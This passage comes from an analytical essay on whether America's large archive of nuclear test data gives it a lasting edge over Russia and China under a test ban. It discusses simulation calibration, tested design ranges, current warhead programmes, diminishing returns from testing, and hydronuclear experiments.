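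Designers could not accept the discrepancy, because an arbitrary correction that makes a simulation match one device might not work for an altered one. According to Miller, the solution combined new theory, better simulations and experiments to validate them. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says its scientists developed the first three-dimensional quantitative model of energy balance in an exploding weapon.

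The physicist Omar Hurricane won an Energy Department award in 2009, almost certainly for this work. The citation, DOE Office of Science's *Omar Hurricane, 2009*, refers only to a "longstanding nuclear weapons physics anomaly". In Physics Today's *LLNL Physicist Omar Hurricane wins prestigious E.O. Lawrence Award* (2009), Hurricane describes about a decade of work by many people, who identified the physical processes, built computer models of them and ran experiments to check the models. Goodwin said the resulting model could predict warhead performance across a wide range of conditions. Miller had worked on the same anomaly as a designer nearly thirty years earlier.

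The details are classified, so outsiders have to rely on Livermore's account of its success. If that account is right, data that had seemed inconsistent with basic physics became evidence for a better model. Governments without comparable tests might not have noticed that their simulations had a problem, even if they understood conservation of energy as well as Livermore did.

### Artificial intelligence in the archive

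Scientists can reuse old data only if they can find it. The classified library at Los Alamos holds more than ten million items, including films, drawings, reports and handwritten notebooks, and its staff answer about 1,500 requests a year. In October 2025 Gibson reported that the library was building AI search and indexing tools. Her article does not describe AI models that run weapon simulations or assess warheads, though classified work may well go further.

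Better search would help, but a document's wording does not always show whether it is relevant. The National Academies committee praised a Los Alamos designer, J. Mercer-Smith, for cataloguing several hundred underground tests so that new designers could find the closest precedents for their work. It noted that a test may be relevant because the device resembled a modern warhead, or because a quite different device revealed a sensitivity that the modern one might share. Designers can find similar devices fairly easily with an index, but a person or an AI model needs to understand the physics to recognise a shared sensitivity.

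An AI model trained to predict warhead performance directly from the test records would be limited by the same shortage of data as human designers. It could learn only from the old tests, many of which have few measurements and some of which contain errors. Scientists can produce any number of additional examples by simulation, but a model trained on those would reproduce the simulation's errors.

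### More valuable and less necessary

Simulation and laboratory work have made data from old tests less necessary for some purposes. Miller says scientists can now measure the ageing of high explosives directly. They can study some other changes with scaled-down experiments, and they have replaced some adjustable parameters with models based on measured physics. A country with good laboratories may not need a large test archive for questions like these.

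Simulation has made the test archive more valuable for understanding how a complete warhead behaves. Computers in the 1990s could not include enough physics to explain many of the old results, so designers often had to adjust parameters and move on. With better codes, they are more likely to trace a discrepancy between a simulation and an old test to a specific mistake. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) says the American programme has developed tools for using past tests in future nuclear weapons work, although confidence still extends only to designs within the tested range.

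If a simulation could one day reproduce every past test from physical laws and laboratory measurements, without calibration, scientists would need the archive only to confirm its results. A rival that obtained the same code could then do without most of the test data. Miller's statement that no single approach can reproduce all the American data suggests that such a simulation was still some way off in 2025.

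Miller's change of mind is good evidence that the data have become more useful. In March 1992 he told Congress that the United States was not ready for much stricter limits on testing because it had no other way to ensure that its weapons worked. In 2025 he concluded that the country did not currently need tests for this purpose. The archive of test data had barely grown, because the country had conducted only a handful more tests, all in 1992. But the experiments and simulations that scientists could combine with the data had improved enormously.

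## Which new warheads can be built without new tests

Designers trust their simulations most for warheads that resemble ones they have already exploded, so a test ban restricts work on unfamiliar designs much more than changes to tested ones. Designers can still alter a warhead if they stay close enough to past tests to be confident in the result. The ban doesn't limit how many warheads a country builds, which missiles carry them or how accurate those missiles are.

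A country's tested design range is the set of designs that its scientists trust without a new test. Better simulation may widen this range a little, but it stays roughly fixed under a ban. The United States has run the most tests, so it almost certainly has the widest range. The lock-in argument holds only if that range also includes weapons that the United States wants and its rivals can't match.

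### Why designers trust some untested designs

Suppose a country has tested three versions of a device that differ only in one quantity, *x*. When *x* was 10, 12 and 14 units, the yields were 100, 120 and 140. The formula *y* = 10*x* fits all three results. So does a second formula:

*y* = 10*x* + 0.25(*x* − 10)(*x* − 12)(*x* − 14)

The extra term is zero at each of the three tested values. At *x* = 11, between two tests, the formulas predict yields of 110 and 110.75, so it hardly matters which is right. At *x* = 6, well outside the tests, they predict 60 and 12. If the true yield is 12, a designer who picked the wrong formula would expect five times that.

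Real designers also know a lot of physics, which rules out many formulas that would fit the data. They can therefore make predictions somewhat beyond the range of their tests. But the laser scientists at Livermore who expected early ignition also knew a lot of physics, and they were wrong for years.

A design between two tested ones isn't always reliable either. Boost gas in a primary may fail to ignite if conditions fall slightly short, and a threshold like this could lie between two tests. Warheads also differ in many ways at once. An engineer might combine a primary from one test with a secondary from another, though the two have never been tested together. Which designs the existing tests cover is therefore a matter of judgement, and two competent laboratories could disagree.

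### The National Academies' findings

In 2012 a National Research Council committee found that the recognised nuclear powers could probably modify their weapons under a test ban if the changes stayed within the range of designs they had already tested. It judged that Russia and China were unlikely to be able to deploy new types of strategic weapon outside that range without several multi-kiloton tests. The committee thought that a completed monitoring system and American intelligence would probably detect tests of that size, even if the testers tried to hide them.

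The same limit applies to the United States. The committee mentions advanced concepts that American scientists studied during the testing era but never turned into weapons, mainly because the military had no validated requirement for them. Finishing them would have taken several multi-kiloton tests, and the committee thought it probably still would.

These findings concern how confident a country can be that a new warhead will work. A government in a hurry might deploy a warhead that American laboratories would refuse to certify, and it might work. The committee also did not describe how wide the Russian and Chinese ranges are. If Zhang's figures for the last Chinese tests are right, China's range already includes missile warheads nearly as efficient as American ones, and may include most of the warheads China wants.

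Weapons within the range can still be new in a military sense. The committee thought that Russia could almost certainly field new low-yield battlefield weapons based on past designs without testing, and that the United States could very probably do the same. In 2019 the United States began producing the W76-2, a low-yield version of an existing submarine warhead, and it had deployed the weapon by early 2020 without a nuclear test.

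### France's last tests

France used its final tests to prepare for a ban. It conducted six between September 1995 and January 1996, signed the treaty later that year and then dismantled its Pacific test site. According to a 2008 French government paper quoted by the National Research Council, France would need to replace its warheads as they reached the end of their lives, but it could not guarantee identical copies without nuclear tests. It therefore planned new warheads around a "robust warhead" concept, which it had validated in the final series.

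Trying to copy an old warhead exactly can be risky, because factories close and suppliers change their materials, and a warhead with thin margins could be sensitive to a difference that nobody thought important. A robust design presumably has larger margins, so small differences in manufacture matter less. France had tested such a design, which later engineers could reproduce without matching it exactly.

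The first of these warheads entered service on an air-launched missile in 2009, and a second followed on submarine missiles. Both were still in service in 2026. French scientists certify them based on how close they are to the concept tested in 1995 and 1996, using simulation, x-ray images of implosions and experiments with a large laser.

France conducted about a fifth as many tests as the United States, yet it has fielded new warheads under the moratorium. It apparently benefited a lot from a final series of a few tests chosen with later designs in mind. American scientists had no such series, but they had many more old designs to choose from.

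### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

The United States tried to develop a warhead similar to the French design without the final tests. Congress first funded the Reliable Replacement Warhead in late 2004 and wanted the laboratories to be able to certify it without a nuclear test. Cold War designers had sought the highest possible yield from a small, light warhead, which left thinner margins. By 2004 American missiles carried fewer warheads, so designers could accept more weight in return for larger margins, safer explosives and easier manufacture.

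Livermore and Los Alamos submitted competing designs. In March 2007 the NNSA chose Livermore's, mainly because it stayed closer to a previously tested device. The Los Alamos design had more novel features.

JASON reviewed the plan that year and found progress, but concluded that certification without a test was not yet assured and asked for more experiments and analysis. In December 2007 Congress refused to fund further development, and the Obama administration ended the programme in 2009.

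The cancellation doesn't show that the warhead would have failed or needed a test. Many in Congress wanted a new nuclear strategy before a new warhead, and JASON had reported in 2006 that plutonium was ageing more slowly than people had feared. When Robert Gates warned in 2008 that the country needed either modernisation or testing, he was partly trying to save this programme.

JASON's review is more useful evidence. The Livermore team had the world's largest test record, a cautious design and a tested device to start from, but outside experts still wanted more work before they would trust the result.

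### The W93 and other American programmes

The United States has several warheads in development or early production, each based on something it has tested. The dates below come from the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, its budget request for its weapons programmes, except for the W93's starting point.

| Weapon | Carrier | Starting point | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
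| B61-13 | Bomber | B61 bomb | First unit in May 2025 |
| W80-4 | Air-launched cruise missile | W80 warhead | First unit by September 2027 |
| W80-5 | Sea-launched cruise missile | W80 family | Limited deployment by September 2032 |
| W87-1 | Land-based ballistic missile | W87-0 warhead | First unit in fiscal 2033 |
| W93 | Submarine-launched ballistic missile | Previously tested nuclear components | First unit in fiscal 2035 |

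Staying close to an existing weapon saves time. The NNSA completed the first B61-13 less than two years after announcing the programme. The Department of Energy says the W80-5's tight schedule requires a design that borrows heavily from weapons already in service and needs only limited testing and analysis.

The W93 is the most ambitious of the five. Los Alamos is designing the warhead's nuclear explosive package, which contains the primary and secondary. According to *Full ahead for the W93* (Spivey 2025), an article in the laboratory's magazine, the design combines previously tested nuclear components with modern manufacturing techniques and advanced materials. The laboratory completed its feasibility study in March 2025.

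The navy announced on 24 September 2026 that the W93 and its re-entry body had entered engineering and manufacturing development (Satam, 2026, *U.S. Navy Advances New W93 Nuclear Warhead for Trident Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles*). Engineers now have to complete the production design and prove that factories can make it. In August, Sandia National Laboratories announced that it had launched a small research rocket to collect data to compare with its simulations. The W93's first flight test should follow about two years after that launch. Flight tests check how a weapon survives its journey and involve no nuclear explosion.

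Energy Department officials told Congress in April 2024 that they would build the W93 without nuclear testing, according to The Washington Times (2024). They served in the Biden administration, so their promise doesn't bind the current one. But the department's W93 experiments planned for fiscal 2027 are hydrodynamic tests (implosions without a nuclear explosion), ground tests and flight tests. Scientists will have to justify certification with these tests, simulation and the archive of nuclear test data.

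The phrase "previously tested nuclear components" leaves open whether those components ever exploded together. If they didn't, or if the new materials behave differently, the laboratories will face much the same questions JASON asked about the Reliable Replacement Warhead. The W93 is good evidence that American officials believe they can build a new warhead without testing, but it won't be evidence that they can until the laboratories certify it, probably in the 2030s.

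### Britain's Astraea

Britain is developing a warhead called Astraea, or the A21, for the same Trident missile. It committed to a replacement warhead in February 2020. In an annual update to Parliament, the UK government said Astraea would be the first British warhead developed since underground testing ended. It plans to rely on simulation and on laboratory work with materials, implosions and lasers, including experiments at an x-ray facility near Dijon that it shares with France. In October 2024, British scientists completed the first of a series of implosion trials that they need before the design phase can begin.

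Luke Pollard, a British defence minister, told Parliament in December 2025 that Astraea was still in the concept phase, which puts it well behind the W93. The UK Defence Journal's *UK confirms new Astraea nuclear warhead progressing* reports that the warhead should enter service in the 2030s and will use insensitive high explosives and technologies from a joint project with the United States.

Britain has conducted 45 tests, as many as China, and more than half of Britain's were joint tests with the United States. If 45 tests are enough for Britain to design a modern warhead, they might be enough for China too, although Britain also has American help. Under a 1958 agreement the two governments exchange nuclear information, materials and technology. Pollard said that Britain would design, develop and make Astraea itself, and that it was working with American officials to keep the warhead compatible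 with Trident.

Outsiders can't easily know how much American test data British designers use. If they use a lot, Astraea shows that the American archive is valuable enough to make up for an ally's short test record. If they use little, Astraea is evidence that a country can modernise with a few dozen tests and good laboratories, which would weaken the lock-in argument as it applies to China.

### New weapons or confidence in old ones

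Most American programmes extend the life of old designs, improve their safety features or adapt them to a new carrier, but the NNSA now wants to go further. Williams (2026), in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*, told a House subcommittee in April that the agency was assessing several novel weapons with the Pentagon, including ways to destroy hard and deeply buried targets. The agency aims to demonstrate new systems within two years and deliver them within another two years. *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026) reports that the agency's 2027 budget request hints at three new designs, one of them probably an air-delivered bomb for use against bunkers.

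In September the agency's head, Williams (2026), described the aim more broadly in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, arguing that the ability to field "bespoke nuclear weapons" quickly would discourage rivals from introducing novel ones. He expects AI models and the government's classified data to help improve warhead designs. His main example is Aires Tide, a vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon meets in flight. Scientists designed it with a commercial AI model and 3D-printed it. They can fly such a vehicle to see whether it works, but under the moratorium they can't detonate a new nuclear explosive to test it.

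The four-year schedule suggests that these weapons will stay inside the tested range. Rombach cites preparation times of up to five years for tests of a new weapon, so a designer who has to deliver in four would probably take a proven nuclear explosive and change its casing, yield or delivery system. The United States did this in the 1990s, when it put an existing B61 bomb into a hardened case to make the ground-penetrating B61-11. A wide tested range gives designers more proven explosives to choose from.

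So the United States can use its test archive to develop usable new weapons, mostly by adapting old ones. It's less clear that the archive lets it develop many more than its rivals can. The National Research Council noted that Russia and China had both modernised their arsenals under the moratorium. Russia tested a wide variety of warheads and can adapt them in the same way. China probably has fewer proven designs to adapt, so an American advantage over China is more plausible.

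American factories are also a limit, and access to more proven designs will not give the United States many more new warheads until production recovers. Williams told the subcommittee that the weapons production system lacked the capability and capacity it needed. Los Alamos is trying to make at least 100 pits, the plutonium cores of primaries, by the end of 2028.

Ambitious designs could also create demands to end the moratorium, which some analysts fear, according to the Congressional Research Service. Rodgers (2017), then an analyst at a group critical of nuclear weapons, predicted that calls for testing would grow as the stockpile moved away from certified designs. He argued that if a change makes a warhead's reliability seriously uncertain, designers should treat this as a "stop" sign and drop the change. His rule would permanently limit the United States to designs within the range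 it has already tested. Officials who want bespoke weapons may not accept it, especially if a promising design falls just outside that range.

### Heavier and simpler designs

A rival might avoid some of the limits of its test record by accepting a worse warhead. The National Research Council committee thought that even a country with no test experience and modest industry could confidently deploy an unboosted, single-stage fission weapon if it had enough nuclear material. Such weapons are bulky and inefficient. The committee did not think a new nuclear state could be confident in a modern two-stage thermonuclear weapon without multi-kiloton tests.

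Russia and China have already tested two-stage weapons, so they can accept extra weight in exchange for larger margins. A missile that can carry 1,200 kilograms of warheads, for example, could hold six weighing 200 kilograms each, or four of a more robust design weighing 300 kilograms each. To deploy 600 warheads, a country would need 100 missiles with the lighter design and 150 with the heavier one. The 50 extra missiles would be expensive, but a country could buy them without learning anything new about warheads. The United States was willing to make a similar trade for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, despite having far more test data.

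A heavier design is a bigger drawback on submarines, which have a fixed number of missile tubes, and for countries short of plutonium if the design needs more of it. Adding weight also doesn't help when a weapon has to be small. But the committee expected that countries with different levels of experience could develop some battlefield weapons with or without the treaty. A ban therefore limits rivals most when they want a new strategic warhead that is both light and powerful.

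## How much knowledge and military advantage more tests give

The United States conducted more than twenty times as many tests as China, but it almost certainly did not learn twenty times as much about warheads. Many of its tests had other purposes, and designers usually learn less from the tenth test of a familiar device than from the first. A better warhead may also add little to a country's military strength if its missiles are inaccurate or easy to destroy.

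### What the American tests were for

Sixty-three of the 1,054 American tests set off more than one device, so the U.S. Department of Energy's official list gives a purpose for each of the 1,149 detonations.

| Main purpose | Detonations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons related | 890 | 77% |
| Weapons effects | 100 | 9% |
| Safety experiments | 88 | 8% |
| Plowshare (civil engineering) | 36 | 3% |
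| Joint tests with Britain | 28 | 2% |
| Vela Uniform (detection research) | 7 | 1% |

These are only the main purposes. An effects test could also give designers useful measurements of the device, and several tests in the weapons-related category also helped develop explosives for Plowshare. The 890 weapons-related detonations varied enormously in yield, but yield doesn't show how much the designers learned. One detonation in June 1957 released as much energy as half a ton of TNT, while the Bravo test of 1954 released 30 million times as much.

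Most of the American tests are also old, with 627 of them, about 60 per cent, conducted before 1970. If recent tests are the most useful for modern warheads, the American lead over China is smaller than the totals suggest. From the start of 1984 until each country stopped testing, the United States conducted 110 tests of its own and China 15, according to yearly counts by the Arms Control Association. That is about seven to one, compared with 23 to one for all tests.

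### How many tests a warhead took

Fetter (1992), in *Reasons for Nuclear Testing*, wrote that designing a new American warhead took at least half a dozen tests. Burrows, Norris and colleagues, in a working paper on French testing up to 1988, estimated six to eight tests for each modern American warhead type and around 20 for each French type. Frankel and colleagues estimated around ten for each American type.

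A survey by the Natural Resources Defense Council of the nuclear powers' arsenals at the end of 1995 allows a rough comparison.

| State | Tests | Warhead types | Tests per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 65 | 16 |
| France | 209 | 10 | 21 |
| China | 43 | 6 | 7 |
| Britain | 45 | 10 | 4.5 |

These ratios overstate how many tests it took to develop one warhead type, because they include effects tests, safety tests and tests of weapons that never entered service. The United States cancelled another 25 types before production. Dividing the 890 weapons-related detonations among all 90 types gives about ten each, which agrees with Frankel and colleagues.

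Britain needed few tests because it could use American design information. The Council believed that most British warheads were nearly direct copies of American ones. France had much less help. According to Burrows and colleagues, President Kennedy offered assistance in 1963 if France would give up atmospheric testing, but President de Gaulle refused because he expected conditions that would limit French independence. The difference between Britain's 4.5 tests per type and France's 21 therefore reflects access to other countries' results more than the skill of the designers.

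China's ratio is harder to interpret. Its designers may have learned a lot from each test, but they may also have accepted more uncertainty or attempted fewer difficult designs. A single difficult design could take up a large part of the programme. Reed lists four failed tests of a neutron bomb between October 1982 and October 1984, a success in December 1984 and a final proof test in 1988. China used six of its 45 or so tests on this weapon, which it apparently never deployed. The United States could absorb such a run of failures much more easily, having conducted 96 tests of its own in 1962 alone.

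### Diminishing returns

A simple model shows why a country with few tests might gain more from the next one. Suppose every test measures the same quantity, with independent random errors of the same typical size. Averaging *n* results then leaves an uncertainty proportional to 1/√*n*. The table below sets the uncertainty after one test at 100.

| State | Tests | Uncertainty | After ten more tests | Reduction |
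|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 45 | 14.9 | 13.5 | 9.5% |
| Soviet Union or Russia | 715 | 3.74 | 3.71 | 0.7% |
| United States | 1,054 | 3.08 | 3.07 | 0.5% |

Ten more tests would help China far more than the United States, as the lock-in argument assumes. They would cut China's uncertainty by 9.5 per cent, a reduction that would take the United States about 234 more tests. But China would still be far behind, with its uncertainty falling only from 4.8 to 4.4 times the American level. If the model were accurate, a short Chinese series would threaten the American lead much less than supporters of the moratorium suggest.

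The model is inaccurate, mainly because real tests do not all measure the same thing. Suppose the United States wanted an unfamiliar warhead, and only ten of its 1,054 tests were of devices similar enough to be informative. Ten more tests of such devices would reduce its uncertainty about the new warhead by 29 per cent, the same reduction that a country with only ten tests in its history would get. Designers learn less from each additional test of similar devices, but they can again learn a lot from each test when they move to a different kind of device. An American government that wants novel weapons therefore has more to gain from testing than one that only wants to maintain its present warheads.

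Instruments also matter, since a new test with modern detectors might give either country as much information as several from the 1950s. Averaging over many tests removes only random errors, so if scientists misread the debris chemistry in the same way every time, even a thousand tests would not correct the mistake.

Tests of established weapons offer more direct evidence of diminishing returns. According to Fetter, by 1992 nuclear testing had revealed a new problem in a stockpiled American weapon only once. Other tests examined suspected problems, some of which turned out not to exist. Two thirds of all known problems were design errors, which the laboratories found and resolved within four years of a warhead's first production. This suggests that designers would usually have learned little from repeated tests of a mature warhead, though a rare surprise could still be important.

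### How little testing a hydrogen bomb took

Some weapons need very few tests, or none. American forces dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design. Fetter writes that Sweden reportedly also designed a bomb without testing it, in the 1950s, and that its scientists had high confidence in the design. He thought that by 1992 the main obstacle for most countries was getting the uranium or plutonium.

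China exploded a full-yield hydrogen bomb in June 1967, in its sixth test and 32 months after its first test. The United States had taken 87 months and 31 tests. By the Natural Resources Defense Council's count, the Soviet Union took 75 months, Britain 61 and France 102. North Korea claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb in September 2017, in its sixth test. The explosion was far larger than its earlier ones, but outsiders cannot confirm the design from the yield alone.

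Countries that start later have an easier task. They know that a hydrogen bomb is possible, and China's designers probably also had help from foreign publications, traces of other countries' tests and espionage. China's six tests in the 1960s are therefore not comparable to six American tests in the 1940s. But any later country trying to catch up has the same advantage, which makes a head start in testing less valuable than it looks.

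The first hydrogen bombs were much larger and less refined than modern missile warheads. The two-stage device that China tested in December 1966 was too heavy to deliver as a weapon, and a bomber dropped the one it tested in 1967. According to Reed, China first used what he calls a sophisticated primary in September 1992, in the 38th test on his list. China needed six tests to get a working hydrogen bomb, and more than 30 others over 25 years to make that much progress in shrinking and refining it. The number of tests seems to matter most in this later stage.

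Chinese scientists told Reed's sources that the September 1992 test completed the development of their arsenal. Reed attributes the eight later explosions on his list to engineering, safety and reliability, and says several of the devices used or probably used insensitive high explosive. But Ray thinks most of the 1990s tests served to develop lighter warheads. Both may be partly right, because putting a safer explosive into a light warhead requires redesigning its primary.

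### Why Russia is a different case

Rombach describes the Soviet total of 715 tests as "of comparable magnitude" to the American one. Under the square-root model, Russia's uncertainty would be only about a fifth greater than America's. The totals from the start of 1984 onward were also close, at 84 Soviet tests and 110 American ones.

Soviet designers had plenty of opportunity to learn. Their warheads went on more than 75 types of weapon, according to the Natural Resources Defense Council, and their tests released a total of about 285 megatons, compared with 179 for American tests. A single explosion in 1961 accounted for at least 50 of the Soviet megatons, so the larger total doesn't mean that they learned more. But neither the number nor the size of the tests is good evidence that Russia lacks experience.

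A claim that the United States has a lasting lead over Russia therefore needs evidence that American scientists measured more in each test, kept better records or made better use of them later. Siegfried Hecker's point about superior American computing concerns later use. If he is right, the advantage comes mostly from what the United States did with its data after 1992, not from having conducted 339 more tests.

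### How good China's tests were

Rombach argues that China's test record is poorer in quality as well as smaller. He calls its instruments "inferior" and "comparatively rudimentary", but does not describe them. Reed, a former American weapon designer, thinks the instruments were as good as American ones, "if not better". Reed relies largely on Danny Stillman, who headed technical intelligence at Los Alamos and toured Chinese weapon facilities in 1990.

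Reed says the fastest Chinese oscilloscopes could record signals at 1.5 gigahertz, well beyond Western instruments of the time. Speed is important because a nuclear explosion lasts less than a microsecond. He also describes a Chinese pinhole camera that took two images of the fusing gas in a primary, so scientists could compare two places in the device at the same moment, or the same place at two moments. About a hundred cables carried data to trailers near a test. Designers put trace elements at chosen points in a device so that the debris would show the temperature and neutron exposure at those points.

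Two other American visitors gave a more mixed account in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Behind the bamboo curtain* (2020). John Hopkins, who had led the laboratory's test division, counted about as many cables coming out of one or two shafts at Lop Nur as in an American test, and they appeared to be good fibre-optic ones. But he thought Chinese hardware generally looked much more primitive, as if a college student had made it. He judged that China was not far behind in its understanding of weapon physics but was weaker in engineering. His colleague Terry Hawkins recalled that the United States was then so far ahead that China would have gained most from any collaboration.

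These accounts are not independent, since Hawkins travelled with Stillman. The Chinese hosts also chose what to show, so a fast oscilloscope on display does not prove that every test had one. Hopkins remembered buildings that smelled of fresh paint and believed the hosts wanted the Americans to go home impressed.

Even so, Reed's specific observations are better evidence about the instruments than Rombach's brief description, and Hopkins's count of the cables partly supports them. Rombach may be right about many of the earlier tests. According to Reed's list, scientists first used the two-image camera in a nuclear test in September 1992, so the best measurements probably came from the last few tests, which are also the most relevant to China's present warheads. China's small number of tests is a clearer weakness than the quality of the final ones.

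China had more trouble with drilling and computing. Its test shafts were 2 to 2.5 metres across, well within the American range, but the crews Stillman saw were cutting through granite at only two metres a day. Hopkins said a shaft took China about a year, compared with a month or a few months in Nevada. Shortages of equipment therefore limited how often China could test. Its designers were also short of computing power, so they could not learn as much from their results as American designers could. China partly made up for this with a larger theoretical design staff, which Hopkins put at about 600, more than at Los Alamos and Livermore combined.

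A shortage of computers is much easier to fix after a test ban than a shortage of tests. If Reed is right about the instruments, China has some very good measurements that its scientists could not fully use in the 1990s but can analyse much better now. Hopkins made a similar point about manufacturing. He said China could not make the smallest and most efficient warheads when he visited, but added, "Today they can."

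### What a better warhead is worth

Designers used many tests to get more yield from less weight. For a military planner, extra yield is often less useful than better accuracy. The distance at which a blast produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield, so doubling the yield extends that distance by only 26 per cent. Against a hardened target such as a missile silo, halving a missile's typical miss distance helps about as much as multiplying the yield by eight.

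Schneider reports that Zhang rates a Chinese warhead as 80 per cent as efficient as the American W88. If efficiency means yield for a given weight, a Chinese warhead as heavy as the W88 would have 80 per cent of its yield. Its blast would produce the same pressure out to about 93 per cent of the distance. China could make up for this with a missile about 7 per cent more accurate, which it could flight-test without breaking any moratorium on nuclear tests.

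A more efficient warhead is valuable because it weighs less for the same yield. If Chinese warheads were 80 per cent as efficient as American ones, each would have to be 25 per cent heavier to match the American yield, and China would need about a quarter more missiles to deliver the same number of warheads.

Fetter thought that custom-made warheads had rarely been necessary. Nearly every American nuclear weapon system had one, but most systems deployed in the previous two decades could have used warheads already in the stockpile. The MX missile, for example, could have carried the warheads of the older Minuteman III. The changes that did strengthen deterrence had not depended on nuclear tests. Longer-range missiles let submarines hide in more of the ocean, and cruise missiles helped bombers deal with improved Soviet air defences.

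Fetter argued that the United States could do without further tests, but he did not claim that earlier ones had been useless. The MX could have used an existing warhead only because designers had already tested suitable ones. His argument is strongest for a country that already has a good range of tested warheads, as the United States certainly did by 1992 and China may have by 1996.

He also distinguished between how reliable weapons are and how much confidence people have in them. Deterrence depends on confidence, because neither side finds out how well the warheads work unless deterrence fails. If 95 per cent of American warheads would work but only 80 per cent of a rival's, the rival could get the same number of explosions by launching 19 per cent more warheads. Extra warheads would not help if all the rival's warheads had the same hidden flaw, but an enemy would be reckless to count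 on that. Doubts about their weapons might still make the rival's leaders more cautious.

In 1990 Chinese scientists admitted to Stillman that an accident could cause some of their weapons to produce a nuclear yield. American designers had done more to prevent this. Their work protected Americans from accidents with their own weapons, but it gave the United States no obvious military advantage over China.

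Completely new kinds of weapon could offer a larger advantage, though not necessarily a desirable one. In the early 1990s some American designers wanted to test warheads that would penetrate the ground, and others had worked on lasers powered by nuclear explosions. Fetter argued that penetrating warheads would be most useful for a first strike against an enemy's command centres. The lasers might never have worked, and if they had, he thought they would have been better at destroying warning satellites than at stopping missiles. A rival that feared such an attack would have more reason to strike first, so developing these weapons successfully might have made the United States less safe.

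Fetter believed that a ground-penetrating weapon would need nuclear tests, but the United States later made at least a modest version, the B61-11, from an existing bomb without nuclear testing.

### China's growing arsenal

Rombach says that China has expanded its arsenal from 300 to 600 warheads in recent years and may have 1,500 by 2035. The American estimates that Zhao cites start lower, at about 200 in 2019. On either count, China has at least doubled its arsenal while announcing no nuclear tests. The American lead in test data did not prevent this expansion, and more Chinese warheads would now survive an American first strike and get past missile defences.

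During the Cold War, the Soviet Union lagged several years behind the United States in the quality and number of its weapons, according to the Natural Resources Defense Council, but its stockpile reached 45,000 warheads in 1986, compared with an American peak of 32,500 in 1967. Any lead in warhead quality the United States still had by the 1980s did not give it anything like the superiority that McNamara had hoped in 1963 to prolong.

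The growth of China's arsenal did depend on its earlier tests, however. At the end of 1995 the Council counted only seven Chinese missiles with a range of 13,000 kilometres, each carrying one warhead of three to five megatons. China could have built more of them, but mobile intercontinental missiles needed a much lighter warhead. China would not have had a tested one if it had stopped testing in 1986, when its scientists warned that time was running out. The tests that produced this warhead had great military value because they let China move its missiles around and hide them. Another series of tests that made the warhead 10 per cent lighter would probably matter much less.

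American accusations of secret Chinese testing complicate the comparison. If China did test in 2020, some of its newest warheads may have benefited. But its arsenal could have grown without new tests, since China could make more copies of designs it had finished by 1996.

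## Whether rivals can obtain equivalent data without open testing

A country can get knowledge similar to what American test data provides without testing openly. It can run very small nuclear tests, steal the results of another country's tests, or receive them from an ally. Governments have used all three methods, although supporters of the lock-in argument often describe American test data as something no rival can replicate. The governments that benefited most usually had some test experience of their own.

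### American and Soviet hydronuclear tests

The United States ran very small nuclear tests, called hydronuclear tests, during its first moratorium. Los Alamos conducted 35 between 1958 and 1961, and Livermore conducted 11, according to the National Research Council. After full-scale testing stopped, scientists had realised that some warheads already in production might not be "one-point safe", meaning that an accident that set off the conventional explosive at a single point might cause a nuclear explosion. They limited the nuclear energy in each experiment to that of one pound of explosive, and the largest release was less than a hundredth of a pound. President Eisenhower decided that experiments this small were not nuclear weapon tests. American scientists thought about using the method to develop weapons, but full-scale testing resumed in 1961 and they never tried it.

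Soviet scientists used hydronuclear tests for much more than safety. Viktor Mikhaylov, the atomic energy official whose 1999 remarks worried American senators, listed 85 conducted at Semipalatinsk between 1958 and 1989, and Russian experts put the total at about 90. Around 40 experiments between 1958 and 1963 measured how plutonium and uranium behave at extreme pressures and temperatures. Designers need such data to calculate how any warhead will perform, so these experiments helped the whole Soviet programme. The 46 American tests were mostly for checking the safety of particular warheads.

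Mikhaylov classed any test with a yield below one ton as a laboratory experiment and left it out of his catalogue of Soviet nuclear tests. The usual Soviet total of 715 therefore omits these experiments, which are a useful source of data. The United States and Russia also define hydronuclear tests differently. The traditional American limit is a nuclear yield equal to 2 kilograms of explosive, while the Russian limit is 100 kilograms.

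Because of this history, the National Research Council's committee concluded (finding 4-3) that hydronuclear tests could help Russia somewhat in maintaining or modernising its weapons, though probably not in developing new strategic ones. The committee knew of no Chinese hydronuclear experience, and a Chinese weapons official had told two of its members that China does not conduct such tests.

The committee expected hydronuclear tests to have limited value for the United States. American laboratory directors told it that even if allowed to run them, they would rather spend the money on simulation and other experiments. The committee thought x-ray machines and subcritical experiments could supply much the same information. A country with less capable laboratories might have more use for hydronuclear tests, so a rival's interest in them could be a sign that it is behind in other kinds of experiment.

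### What each yield level could teach

The National Research Council's committee also listed what countries could plausibly achieve with tests of different sizes, separating countries with a lot of test experience or design skill from those with less. The table below condenses its list. Experienced countries could do everything in both the middle and last columns, and each row adds to the rows above it.

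| Yield | Less experienced countries | More experienced countries could also |
|---|---|---|
| Subcritical | Study materials, and certify a simple and bulky fission weapon | Gain limited insight into boosted weapons |
| Below 1 ton | Build experience with weapon physics | Check one-point safety, some unboosted designs and some problems with simulations |
| 1 to 100 tons | Check one-point safety and work on unboosted designs | Develop low-yield weapons |
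| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Improve fission designs and gain confidence in some small weapons | Prove compact weapons of up to 1 kiloton, and check some untested designs and simulations |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | Begin developing low-yield boosted weapons | Develop and fully test some low-yield thermonuclear weapons |
| Above 10 kilotons | Eventually develop full boosted and thermonuclear weapons | Develop new configurations of these weapons and more advanced concepts |

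The committee warned that any such table risks oversimplifying. It concluded overall, in finding 4-11, that the value of a low-yield test depends on how much the country already knows. An established nuclear power could use such tests to partly validate its simulations and modernise its arsenal. A less experienced country could gain confidence from physics experiments or develop inefficient fission weapons, which might still threaten its neighbours.

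This complicates the lock-in argument, which assumes that the lagging country learns more from the next test. That is probably true of full-scale tests, but a very small test shows only the beginning of what a warhead does, and designers have to calculate the rest. Designers who have already compared their calculations with hundreds of full explosions can do this with more confidence. Small tests may therefore teach Russian designers more than Chinese designers, even though China is further behind.

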